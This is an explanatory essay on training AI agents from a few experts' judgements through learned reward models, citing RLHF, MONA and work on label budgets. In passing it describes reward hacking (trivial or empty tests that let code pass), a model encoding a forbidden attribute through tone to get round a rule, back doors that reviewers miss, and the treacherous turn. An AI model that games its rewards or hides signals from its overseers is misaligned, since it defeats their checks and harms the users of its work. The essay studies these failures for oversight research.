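# Training AI systems at scale on the judgements of a few human experts

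## How a few experts' judgements become a training signal

Developers train many AI systems on people's judgements: someone scores what the system has done, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For some kinds of behaviour, only a few specialists can give a sound score, and they have little time to do it. One way to deal with the shortage is to have the specialists score a sample of what the system does, fit a statistical model to their scores, and use the model to score the rest.

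Suppose that an AI coding agent, a program that writes and tests code on its own, submits 20,000 changes to a company's code base in a few months. Five engineers know the code well enough to tell which changes do harm. Most of the changes work, but a few open a security hole while passing every automated test. The discussion under *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, a 2024 essay by Buck Shlegeris, describes what reviewing such a change involves. The reviewer has to rate how good the change is and decide whether it does damage. To do this, she needs to understand parts of the code base, the purpose of the change and the tests that the agent added, and she may want to read the record of everything the agent did. Shlegeris himself argues that people could eventually understand almost any single action of an AI system if they investigated it long enough, but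 they cannot spend that long on each of very many actions.

Companies already face a version of this. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies one company that gave its developers a "2x" mandate. The share of code changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, so the company had no obvious sign of damage. However, developers only undo faults that somebody has noticed.

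Projects do accept some harmful changes. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, ran a static scanner, which searches code for known risky patterns, over 675 security-related changes made by AI agents up to August 2025. They found that 104 (15.4%) introduced at least one new weakness, and that projects accepted many of these. A scanner misses weaknesses that nobody has written a pattern for, and some of its alarms are false, so the true rate of harm could be higher or lower. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, point out that even a correct change can still be hard to review if it arrives without a rationale or test evidence. The 239 practitioners they surveyed said their review effort depended on such things.

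### Policies, rewards and the number of verdicts

The training method is reinforcement learning, which treats the system being trained as a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. An action is whatever the judge assesses as one unit, such as an answer, a plan, a code change or an agent's whole run. A reward is a number that rates an action, and training adjusts the policy to raise the average reward.

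*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a widely used procedure that compares actions within a group. The policy produces several actions for the same task, and each receives a reward. The algorithm then computes each action's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts at one bug fix earn 7, 6, 4 and 3, the mean is 5, the standard deviation is about 1.6, and the advantages are roughly +1.3, +0.6, −0.6 and −1.3. The algorithm makes attempts like the first two more probable and attempts like the last two less so. The rewards are the only information about the engineers' wishes that the update uses, so if the attempt that earned 7 contains a back door that the judge missed, the policy will produce more attempts like it.

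Such training needs many rewards, because each update changes the policy only slightly and the next update needs rewards on new actions from the changed policy. The number of rewards is the main obstacle when only an expert can score the actions, but it hardly matters when a program can score them by checking a mathematical answer or running tests. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) measured how many rewards training needs on two tasks without an automatic check, writing short stories and planning experiments in AI safety research. They used a simulated expert, a stronger AI model that plays the human expert's part, which made it possible to score every action. Training took up to the order of 100,000 scored samples. If a human engineer took ten minutes per verdict, 100,000 verdicts would take about 16,700 hours, or more than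 eight years of full-time work.

### The loop

The proposal replaces most of those verdicts with predictions. Write R_exp(a) for the score that the expert gives action a, and R_pr(a) for the score that a learned proxy gives it. A learned proxy, also known as a reward model, is a model that developers fit to the experts' labels so that it can score new actions in the experts' place. A label is whatever the expert records about an action: a score, a preference between two actions or a written assessment. In the coding case the loop runs like this:

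1. The developers run the current policy on many tasks and keep the 20,000 changes it produces.
2. The engineers label some of them, say 500, which is 2.5%.
3. The developers fit R_pr to the 500 labels.
4. They train the policy by reinforcement learning against R_pr, which can score 100,000 new changes without taking up any engineer's time.
5. After a while they stop, sample changes from the new version of the policy, ask the engineers for labels on those, refit R_pr and carry on.

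The process returns to the experts because the first 500 labels describe the work of an earlier version of the policy. After some training, the agent writes different code with different faults, and the proxy has not been trained on any expert verdicts about that code. Labels on actions from the current version of the policy are called on-policy labels.

Ye and Benton's experiments follow this loop closely. One version trains the policy until a higher proxy score stops bringing a higher expert score (the point where over-optimisation begins), then collects fresh written feedback and updates the proxy. Another retrains the proxy on the expert's full assessments at fixed intervals. This second version matched the full gain from direct expert scoring with a tenth of the expert samples on the research-planning task and a third on the stories. That reduces the expert work, but by less than one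 might hope. A tenth of 100,000 is still 10,000 expert samples, which at ten minutes each would keep all five engineers busy for about two months.

### Two ways to fit the proxy

If the labels are scores, the standard rule is regression: choose the proxy for which the average of (R_pr(a) − R_exp(a))² over the labelled actions is smallest. Take a toy proxy that can see only one thing about a code change, the number x of functions that it alters without adding a test. The engineers give 9 to a change with x = 0, 5 to one with x = 1 and 4 to one with x = 2. The straight line with the least squared error is

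R_pr = 8.5 − 2.5x.

The proxy gives the three labelled changes 8.5, 6 and 3.5, with a mean squared error of 0.5, and it gives 1 to a new change with x = 3 that no engineer has looked at. It also gives 8.5 to every fully tested change, even one with a security hole. Real proxies are neural networks, often language models, and use far more information than a count of untested functions. They can still make the same kind of mistake wherever the labels don't distinguish the harmless case from the harmful one.

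If the expert compares two actions instead of scoring them, the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each action has a hidden value r, and that the expert prefers a to b with probability

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Two actions of equal value give 0.5, while values of 2 and 1 give σ(1), about 0.73. Fitting means choosing the values that make the recorded choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of −log P over those choices. If the engineers compare a with b four times and pick a three times, the best-fitting gap between their values is ln 3, about 1.10, since σ(1.10) is 0.75. The fitted function r then serves as R_pr. Chess ratings use the same idea to predict how often one player beats another from the gap between their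 ratings.

This formula depends only on the difference between the two values. Adding 10 to both changes no prediction, so comparisons can rank two code changes without establishing whether either is acceptable. An engineer who picks the less dangerous of two dangerous changes produces the same kind of label as one who picks the better of two good ones. When the question is whether an action does harm, comparisons therefore omit important information that scores or written assessments can help supply.

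### Where the idea comes from

Paul Christiano described this scheme in *Efficient feedback*, an early essay on the site Arbital, using the example of a system that answers questions. Training the system to copy human answers gives no credit to good answers that differ from the human ones, and pushes it to answer as people do even where it could do better. Rating the system's own answers avoids this, but the ratings are specific to that system and go out of date as its answers change. Christiano proposed training an evaluator to predict the user's ratings and, at the same time, training the answering system on those predictions. He left open whether the evaluator should give scores or comparisons, but noted in favour of comparisons that scores would need constant readjustment if the standard had to become stricter as the system improved.

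Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used human judgements to train agents on video games and simulated robotics tasks. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better one. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices using the Bradley–Terry rule, trained the agent on that model's rewards, and showed people new clips as the policy changed. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. On eight simulated robotics tasks, the method with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. The method equalled or beat ordinary training on some, but on Qbert the agent never got past the first level. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips,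 for which nobody had a reward function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues fitted their model on the assumption that the rater had a 10% chance of answering at random, since people make mistakes even on obvious pairs. This caps any predicted preference at 95% and limits how much one mistake can affect the fit. They also tested comparisons against regression on exact scores from the simulator. Comparisons did much better on the robotics tasks, where the size of rewards varies widely, and neither method was consistently better on the Atari games. When they collected all the labels at the start of training, the policy learned odd behaviour. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless volleys.

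The judgements in these experiments were easy to make, however. Contractors answered a typical query in three to five seconds, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. If each label took ten minutes, the same 5,000 would take over 800 hours of an engineer's time. The 2017 results are good evidence that a policy can learn from labels on a tiny share of its behaviour, but weaker evidence about cases where a sound label is hard to produce, because anyone could see which robot was closer to a backflip.

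A year later, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) trained a model to predict how an expert would break a hard question into easier ones and combine the answers. They then used the model's predictions in place of the expert's decisions to produce training data. This took tens of thousands of examples from the expert, while ordinary supervised learning of the same tasks took tens of millions. However, the "expert" was a hand-coded algorithm working on toy problems, so the figures can't be applied to human specialists.

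By 2026 the learned proxy had become one source of reward among several. Yang and colleagues sort these sources into levels, from L0 to L4, by how much people must keep supplying during training. At L0 a person provides an answer, preference or judgement for each training example. At L1 developers put human criteria into a reusable evaluator, such as a reward model or a language model with a marking scheme, and apply it to many actions. At L2 rewards come mainly from elsewhere, such as the policy's own confidence, a stored reference answer or outcomes in the environment. At L3 the tasks also no longer depend on continued human design, and at L4 the policy, rewards and tasks develop together while people set goals and limits. The proposal spans L0 and L1, as does standard reinforcement learning from human feedback. The engineers' 500 labels belong to L0 and R_pr to L1.

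A higher level means less human work, but Yang and colleagues state explicitly that it does not measure reliability. For the coding agent, an L2 reward might be whether the program runs as expected. This takes little effort to check, but it gives full marks to a change with a security hole that the tests don't cover. The engineers' knowledge of such holes has to enter the reward through their labels or written criteria.

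### Three assumptions

The loop gives the engineers what they want only if their labels are right. R_exp records what an engineer concluded in the time she had, which may differ from her considered judgement, the one she would reach with all the time and information the case needs. Even the simulated expert in the story-writing experiments was somewhat noisy, and Ye and Benton found that its repeated scores on a single grading task had a standard deviation of four to five points out of 100. Random errors like these largely average out over many labels. But if every engineer overlooks back doors in a ten-minute review, collecting more labels won't correct the error, and a proxy that fits those labels perfectly will give high scores to code that contains them.

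The labelled sample also has to include examples of the problems that matter. If one code change in a thousand contains a back door, the agent's 20,000 changes include about twenty, and a random sample of 500 will more likely than not include none. R_pr then has no example of a back door to learn from, however good the engineers are.

Finally, the proxy has to stay accurate during training. R_pr may agree with R_exp on every change the engineers labelled and still fail later, because the policy moves towards whatever R_pr rewards, including changes it scores too highly by mistake. When Ye and Benton trained against an uncorrected proxy, the expert's scores rose at first and then fell within a few hundred steps. With the toy proxy above, the coding agent could add an empty test to every function it changed, and R_pr would stay at 8.5 whatever the code did.

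## What the impact of an action means, and why experts are asked to judge it

The proposal asks an engineer who labels a code change to score its impact. An action's impact is the good and bad effects it has or would have on the world, including effects nobody asked for. People use the word for three things: the outcome, which is what actually happens; the expected outcome, which is what a competent judge forecasts from the evidence available when the agent acts; and the side effects, which are the changes an action makes beyond its task.

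Suppose a code change saves the company $2,000 of work but leaves a security hole. An engineer estimates that there is a 1% chance of somebody exploiting the hole, and that this would cause $1 million in damage. The expected outcome is $2,000 − 0.01 × $1,000,000, a loss of $8,000. But in 99 cases out of 100, the company gains $2,000. If the agent submitted a hundred such changes and the developers rewarded each one by its outcome, there would be a 37% chance that every change earned a positive reward. A useful label therefore records the expected outcome, including side effects such as the security hole.

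### Side effects without a judge

Some researchers have tried to define side effects by a formula, so that nobody has to judge them. A well-known example is attainable utility preservation. The developers give the agent a list of auxiliary goals, which can be quite arbitrary, and penalise any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them afterwards. Write Q_i(s, a) for the reward that the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in situation s, and ∅ for doing nothing. With n auxiliary goals,

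penalty(s, a) = (1/n) Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

and training subtracts some multiple of this penalty from the task reward. If the agent could score 10 on a goal after doing nothing but only 4 after breaking a machine, that goal contributes 6 to the sum. If the action would let the agent score 16, the goal also contributes 6, because the formula discourages gains in the agent's power as well as losses.

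The formula measures the size of a change but not whether the change is welcome. Fixing a bug that destroyed data might open up many new possibilities and so receive a large penalty. Accidentally creating a security hole might receive almost none, because it hardly changes what the agent can do, even though it greatly changes what an attacker can do. An expert can also judge who gains or loses from a change and how much that matters. Computing the penalty also requires a reliable estimate of everything the agent could achieve afterwards, which researchers can get in a small simulated world but is harder to get for a company's software.

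### A code change and a left turn

Suppose an AI agent adds a search box to a customer database, and its code pastes whatever the user types straight into a database command. All the tests pass because they search for ordinary names, but anyone who types a fragment of the database's command language can read or delete the customer records. The change completes the task, and the outcome stays good until the first attack. However, an engineer who knows this pattern can tell when the agent submits the change that the expected outcome is bad.

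Some critics doubt that anyone can judge a single action in this way. If an AI system turns left at a junction in a maze, they argue, it isn't clear what judging that turn would mean, apart from judging the whole route. Suppose the exit is six steps away by the left branch and ten by the right, but the left branch also contains a dead end that adds thirty steps. Turning left is then better for an agent that knows the way, and worse for one that tends to wander into the dead end. The turn therefore has no expected outcome until the judge decides which agent will take the steps after it.

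In a maze, developers don't need anyone to judge each turn. They can treat the whole route as the action and score where it ends and how long it took, since single turns are unlikely to harm anything and anyone can see whether the agent has reached the exit. The evidence on mazes supports this. *When Intermediate Supervision Doesn't Help* describes neural networks that learned to solve mazes with supervision on their intermediate steps. They reproduced the search strategies that the researchers taught them, but did worse than networks trained end to end on every test of generalisation. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* adds a theoretical result that learning from final outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from verdicts on each step, if the training data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. But the finished search box looks fine despite its fault, so judging it as a whole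 still requires somebody who can recognise the fault.

### The argument for an expert's forecast

The case for using an expert's forecast as the standard has three premises. First, developers care about what an action does to the world, not only whether the agent finished its task. Second, outcomes often come too late to train on, and some cannot be undone. Third, experts foresee outcomes better than any other judge developers could use.

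A measured outcome may cover only some of an action's effects. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a test case in which a language model accepts or rejects simulated loan applications. They constructed the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A system rewarded for "correct" decisions will therefore gain by using nationality, which the developers had forbidden. The unfair treatment of the applicant is part of the action's impact, but the decision's score doesn't include it. A judge who looks at how the system reached its decision has some chance of noticing this treatment.

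Some effects of an action appear too late to use in training, but others appear quickly. An attacker might find the security hole behind the search box two years after the merge, when developers have already replaced the policy that wrote it and nobody can take back the leaked customer records. But a change that crashes the server usually does so within the hour. If timing were the only problem, developers could use outcomes wherever they arrive quickly and ask experts about the rest. Farquhar and colleagues give another reason to prefer forecasts, which applies even when outcomes are available immediately.

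### Rewarding a step for its forecast value

Their method, from Google DeepMind, is called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA. It applies to agents that act in several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each step gets credit for the rewards that come after it, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor γ:

credit for step i = r_i + γ r_(i+1) + γ² r_(i+2) + …

An agent can therefore learn an early step that sets up a high reward later on, by a route that no human would approve of or even notice. MONA cuts off everything after the first term and puts a forecast in its place:

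credit for step i = r_i + (the overseer's estimate of how much the step helps what comes later).

The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the agent went on to achieve. In the maze, she gives the left turn credit because she expects it to help. She also has to decide who to imagine taking the remaining steps. It could be herself, which Farquhar and colleagues consider among the safest options but probably too restrictive, or the agent, which they expect will often be the right approach.

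The MONA paper's clearest experiment uses short programming problems. A language model first writes ten test cases for a problem, and another model scores whether each test is valid and correct, but not whether the tests cover the whole problem. The first model then writes the program and is rewarded for the share of its own tests that the program passes. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all have the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its score on a separate set of good tests was low. MONA lowered the measured reward and raised the score on the good tests. Both versions used the same rewards and differed only in that, under MONA, the test-writing step got no credit for making the next step easier.

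This is good evidence for the training rule but rather weak evidence about human foresight. The test scores came from a language model rather than people, the task had only two steps, and the researchers had told the model being trained to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

A variation on the loan task tests the choice between forecasts and outcomes more directly. The system first rewrote each application without the nationality, then decided from the rewritten text. Under ordinary training, it learned to signal the nationality by describing the same facts in a warmer or more doubtful tone. MONA prevented this. Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the forecast with a simulated outcome, in which a frozen copy of the model finished the task and the rewriting step received the reward for that copy's decision. The system began signalling the nationality again.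 An overseer's approval prevented this only as long as it depended on whether the step looked sensible to her, not on how well things turned out.

An agent trained with MONA cannot learn a good strategy if the overseer fails to see its value. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, which top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer scoring that move in advance would have given it a low score. Farquhar and colleagues accept that, almost by definition, MONA will earn less measured reward than ordinary training. In early 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time, because they thought those systems had limited potential for harm. MONA also does nothing about faults inside a single step, such as a hole that the engineer misses, and the agent still gains by making its work look better to her than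 it is. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

### Training on outcomes after all

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter language model to forecast real events, such as political and corporate decisions, without any human judgement of its answers. They used events whose outcomes were already settled, so they didn't have to wait for the results. They gave the model only news from before a cutoff date, and it estimated the probability p that the event would occur. A separate model with access to later news then determined whether it had. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the first model had assigned to the actual outcome, which is ln p if the event occurred and ln(1 − p) if it didn't.

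A forecast of 90% scores −0.11 if the event occurs and −2.30 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores −0.69 either way. The model gets its best average score by reporting the probability it has grounds for, so the rule discourages overconfidence.

Turtel and colleagues trained a model on 5,120 questions and tested it on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all dated after the training period. Before training, the model's average score on the Metaculus questions was −0.721, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Training raised it to −0.574. The Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, fell from 0.247 to 0.179. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, but without this training, scored 0.211. The gap between stated confidence and actual frequency roughly halved. The researchers generated the data with the platform of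 their own company, Lightning Rod Labs, so an independent replication would be valuable, but they have published the model and the data.

These results weaken the premise that outcomes come too late, because where past cases exist, their outcomes are already known. But a model that forecasts a court case can't earn reward by changing the verdict, whereas a coding agent's actions do change the environment that determines its reward, which is where the smuggling came from. The researchers also discarded every question they couldn't resolve with high confidence, and for code the unresolved cases are often the important ones, such as a back door that nobody has found yet.

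The two approaches can be combined to some extent. A forecaster trained on past security incidents could estimate how often holes of a certain kind get exploited, and the engineer could use that figure in her label. But Farquhar and colleagues warn against relying too much on forecasts. If the overseer in the loan task relied on a prediction market, traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly forecast a high reward. She wouldn't learn from their forecast that the system was cheating, because they would be predicting the score rather than judging whether the action was good.

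### How well experts foresee, and how far they agree

The premise that experts foresee best is the most doubtful of the three. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected over many years from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. These experts did hardly better than well-informed amateurs and worse than simple statistical rules. The questions were about large events years ahead, and many gave the experts little feedback to learn from. An engineer who reviews the search box has an easier task, because the fault is in front of her and she has seen others like it.

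Medical diagnosis is closer to that situation, and agreement there depends heavily on the case. Joann Elmore and colleagues (2015) gave breast biopsies to 115 American pathologists and compared their readings with the consensus of an expert panel. The readings matched in 75% of cases overall, but the rate was 96% for invasive cancer and only 48% for atypia, an abnormality between healthy tissue and cancer. If code reviewers behave similarly, labels on obvious holes will be reliable, but labels on questionable design choices will depend a good deal on the reviewer. Lack of time will add further errors.

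The expert only has to be better than the alternatives, one of which is now another AI system. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI model checked 1,918 factual sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini models. The AI model, which could search the web, was right 87.7% of the time. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among them 80.6%. However, on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using the model's verdict where it was confident and the people's verdict elsewhere gave 89.3% accuracy, although the researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same data they tested it on.

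These people were online workers with no special skill in fact-checking, so the comparison is only weak evidence about experts. It does show that a human judge can be worse than a model on average and still be worth asking about certain cases. Jain and colleagues took the right answers from higher-quality human raters, so even the finding that the AI model did better than people relies on human judgement as the standard.

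Imperfect forecasts can still train a good agent, at least when the errors are random. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a toy world where an agent has to push one block into a hole, but can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. When they added random noise to the overseer's forecasts, an agent trained only on its next step performed the task less consistently. Letting it optimise over a few more of its own steps restored good performance without cheating, even with a lot of noise, but too many steps brought the cheating back.

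### When no single expert can judge the whole action

So far there has been one expert with one level of skill. The five engineers in the example will differ, and each of them will know some parts of the code better than others. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, model this by adding a factor β to the Bradley–Terry rule for comparisons:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(β(a, b) × (r(a) − r(b))).

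Here β is a judge's reliability on the particular pair of actions. Suppose a is better than b by 2. A judge with β = 1 picks a with probability σ(2), about 88%. With β = 0.1, the probability falls to 55%. In this model, all judges have the same underlying values r and differ only in how reliably they apply them.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman trained simulated agents on comparisons from four artificial judges, each reliable in a different region of the task. A simulated walker reached an average reward of 259 when they chose a judge at random for each question, and 890 when they chose the most reliable one. On a pole-balancing task the average rose from 396 to 756, with wide variation between the five runs. These gains are an upper estimate for a real project, because the program knew every judge's β, which a project with human engineers would have to estimate. No judge could compare some pairs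 well, because the two actions came from different specialities. An engineer who knows databases and an engineer who knows encryption may both be poor at judging whether a database change is worse than an encryption change.

Sometimes no expert can say which answer is right, but an expert can still rule out a wrong one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the example of a cardiologist who may be unable to name a patient's disease but is sure that it isn't a heart disease. Suppose a question has K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. The developers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the right answer is in her field. If she says no, she has ruled out one option.

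Such labels are enough to estimate how often an AI system is right. Call its true accuracy A, and let q be the share of questions on which its answer differs from the option that the specialist ruled out. When the system is right, its answer always differs. When it is wrong, its answer is one of K − 1 wrong options, each equally likely to be the one ruled out, so it differs with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). Hence q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1), and solving for A gives

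A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options and q = 0.9, the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

Each of these labels carries less information than a right answer. To match the precision of n ordinary labels, the developers need n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) of these labels, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. For every 100 ordinary labels, they need about 390 with four options and 70% accuracy, and 7,100 with sixteen options and 20% accuracy.

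Yin and colleagues tested the estimator on multiple-choice benchmarks in science, medicine and mathematics, and on two tasks chosen to resemble divided expertise: sorting Japanese financial reports by industry and medical abstracts by type of disease. On the abstracts, the estimated accuracy was 70.4% using ordinary labels and 68.8% using ruled-out options. On the financial reports, with sixteen industries and only 496 reports, the estimates were 19.4% and 10.8%, and the second was nearly useless because its standard deviation was 16 points. Combining both kinds of label usually gave the steadiest estimate. They also used these scores to guide an automatic search for better ways of arranging calls to a language model, and the arrangements it found beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

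Yin and colleagues generated all the ruled-out options from known answers, however, so their experiments confirm the arithmetic but don't show how reliably real specialists rule options out. The method is also hard to apply to harmful actions, because the estimator assumes exactly one right option, while a code change can do several kinds of damage. Yin and colleagues suggest that engineers responsible for different components could each confirm that a bug doesn't come from their part. But some security holes arise only from the way two components interact, so both engineers could truthfully clear their own part.

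### Being the source of values and being right about them

Jain and colleagues argue that human preferences define a set of cases where humans are, by definition, more accurate than any AI system. When they first made this argument, in a December 2024 post, Charlie Steiner objected that the assumption is convenient on easy problems but fails on hard ones.

In their reply, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argued that people are the source of human values, so an action that nobody would endorse, even under the best conditions for thinking it over, doesn't accord with those values. But any one person may be wrong about human values because she is tired, badly informed or poor at seeing what her values imply in an unfamiliar case. Steiner agreed that people are the source, but he doubted that better conditions would lead them to a single answer, since their conclusions shift with the framing of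 the question and with what they happen to have read. He would rather have an AI system learn a notion of human values that tolerates such inconsistency. Bridgers and colleagues answered that checking whether the system had learned this notion correctly would still take human input.

The distinction limits what the engineers' expertise can justify. Whether the search box exposes customer records is a question of fact, and later evidence can show that an engineer got it wrong. How much that exposure matters compared with a faster search is partly a question of values, and the customers have at least as good a claim to be heard on it as she does. A single score out of ten combines both judgements. If the engineers instead write down what they expect to happen and, separately, how bad it would be, the developers can compare the forecasts with later incidents and ask other people how bad the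 outcomes would be.

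## How much expert time each action can get

Given a week, an engineer could probably work out what any one code change will do and how bad that would be, but the agent has submitted 20,000 of them. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris argues that this shortage of expert time is the more central problem in supervising AI systems. Researchers more often describe the problem of a system whose actions are too subtle for any human to understand, however long she spends on them.

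Shlegeris accepts that such actions could exist. Judging one might cost more than the whole AI project, and then the difference between unaffordable and impossible hardly matters. But he expects a lot of the risk to come from early systems that could transform society without being much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that nobody would recognise the danger if a project spent everything it had on investigating one dangerous action by such a system. In practice the project has to divide its experts' time among many actions. The time they can spend judging one action is the per-action budget, and they will miss any fault that takes longer to find.

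The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, attributes the limit to the difficulty of the tasks. As AI systems advance, they take on harder tasks, but humans' ability to evaluate those tasks reliably doesn't keep pace, so at some point training on human feedback starts to fail. Whether extra hours would help depends on the task. An engineer who misses the flaw in the search box in ten minutes would very likely find it in a day. A month might not be enough to find a flaw in a new encryption scheme designed by an AI system, since cryptographers have broken some published schemes only after years of study. Researchers could give experts more time on the same actions and measure how much their verdicts improve. Shlegeris asks for such experiments, especially on finding back doors in code.

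### A thousand hours

Suppose the five engineers can each spare 20 hours a week for 10 weeks. That gives 5 × 20 × 10 = 1,000 hours, and the number of labels they can produce is that total divided by the time per label.

| Time per label | Labels | Share of the agent's 20,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6,000 | 30% |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 5% |
| 10 hours | 100 | 0.5% |

The engineers have 1,000 hours, which allows three minutes per change if they label all 20,000. If a training run needs 100,000 verdicts, they can spend only 36 seconds on each. At ten minutes per verdict, those 100,000 verdicts would take about 16,700 hours, nearly seventeen times what the engineers have.

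Longer reviews also mean that the engineers review fewer changes, so they are less likely to see a rare fault. If one change in a thousand contains a back door, 6,000 randomly chosen changes will include about six, and 1,000 will include about one. A set of 100 has only a 10% chance of including any. The engineers therefore have to weigh the risk of missing a back door in a change they review against the risk that none of the changes they review contains one.

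Some alignment researchers think that developers could afford much longer reviews than they now pay for. A model already trained extensively on short tasks might need only a few thousand labels, or even one thousand, to learn from long ones. With a budget of $2 million, 1,000 labels could cost $2,000 each, enough to pay for roughly ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time. The case for such expensive labels depends on the model needing this little data, which is a conjecture.

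Companies that build AI already run far more agents than their staff could follow. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, September 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. If the five engineers divided their 100 hours a week among that many agents, each agent would get 12 seconds a week.

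Anthropic leaves nearly all the checking to software. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company's automated monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions in August, before the agents carried them out, and blocked about one in 47,000. Another automated system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human. The five engineers could spend two hours on each of those 50. These checks look for dangerous behaviour in working agents and don't produce training labels, but they suggest how small a share of agents' work people can examine closely.

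Human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. If review takes a fifth of the time needed to finish a change, even an agent that wrote code instantly would make the process at most five times faster.

The actions are also getting longer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can complete tasks of at least 16 hours, which is near the limit of what METR's tests can measure. If checking a 16-hour task takes a tenth as long as doing it by hand, each label takes 1.6 hours, and 1,000 hours of expert time is enough for 625 tasks.

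### Too few labels, or labels that come too late

A project can have enough expert hours and still get its labels too late. Shlegeris distinguishes throughput (the number of labels of a given quality that the budget buys) from latency (the delay before a label arrives).

If each of the five engineers labels for four hours a day, they can finish a batch of 500 ten-minute labels in just over four working days, or 12 batches in ten weeks. A ten-hour label takes one engineer two and a half working days. Hiring five more engineers would double the throughput, but a ten-hour label would still take two and a half days unless several people could share the investigation.

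Latency is a problem in training because labels go out of date as the policy changes, and pausing training to wait for them leaves expensive computers idle. With ten-hour labels, the engineers could produce two batches of 50 in the ten weeks, so the developers could fit the proxy once and correct it once. Shlegeris compares this to writing jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to break its own rules. Researchers can write them, but each one takes so long that they can't quickly produce a new set whenever the model changes.

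Delay also matters if experts must approve risky actions in advance, since the agent may have to wait for their verdict. If the agent acts first, a correct verdict may come too late to help. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* identifies a treacherous turn as one difficulty for any approach that relies on people evaluating what a model does. In a treacherous turn, a system behaves well until it has the chance to do serious harm, and then it may cause trouble too quickly for anyone to detect or correct.

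### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) appears to be the first direct test of how to divide a budget between many cheap labels and a few good ones. Mallen and Belrose used yes-or-no versions of seven language tasks, including science questions, reading comprehension and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The good labels were the right answers. The cheap labels came from a small language model with half a billion parameters, which they had trained on each task but still made many mistakes. They then trained a larger model, Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, first on cheap labels and then on good ones. In their main experiments, a good label cost $1 in an invented currency and a cheap one cost 10 cents. They also tried pricing cheap labels at 50 cents and 1 cent.

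The best choice of labels depended on the budget. With $64 or less, Mallen and Belrose did best by buying only cheap, unreliable labels, because the model learned more from 640 unreliable examples than from 64 reliable ones. With $1,024 or more, buying only reliable labels worked best. At $256 and $512, a mixture did better than either kind alone. The cheap labels improved the model until further ones added little, and a smaller number of reliable labels then improved it more.

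For three of the tasks, they also report the best mixture at several budgets. With about $257, it was 90% cheap labels and gave 77% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. If that mixture used the whole budget, it contained about 1,200 cheap labels and 135 good ones, each kind costing roughly half the money. With about $4,100, good labels alone gave 87%.

Putting two labelled examples in the prompt before each question increased accuracy further. The largest gain was with a $65 budget, where accuracy rose from 70% to 75%. At the other budgets, the gain was three points or less. These figures are averages over three training runs, and accuracy varied by two or three points between runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The reliability of the labels in the prompt made little difference, although the quality of the training labels mattered a great deal. Mallen and Belrose think the examples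 helped by showing the model more clearly which task it was doing.

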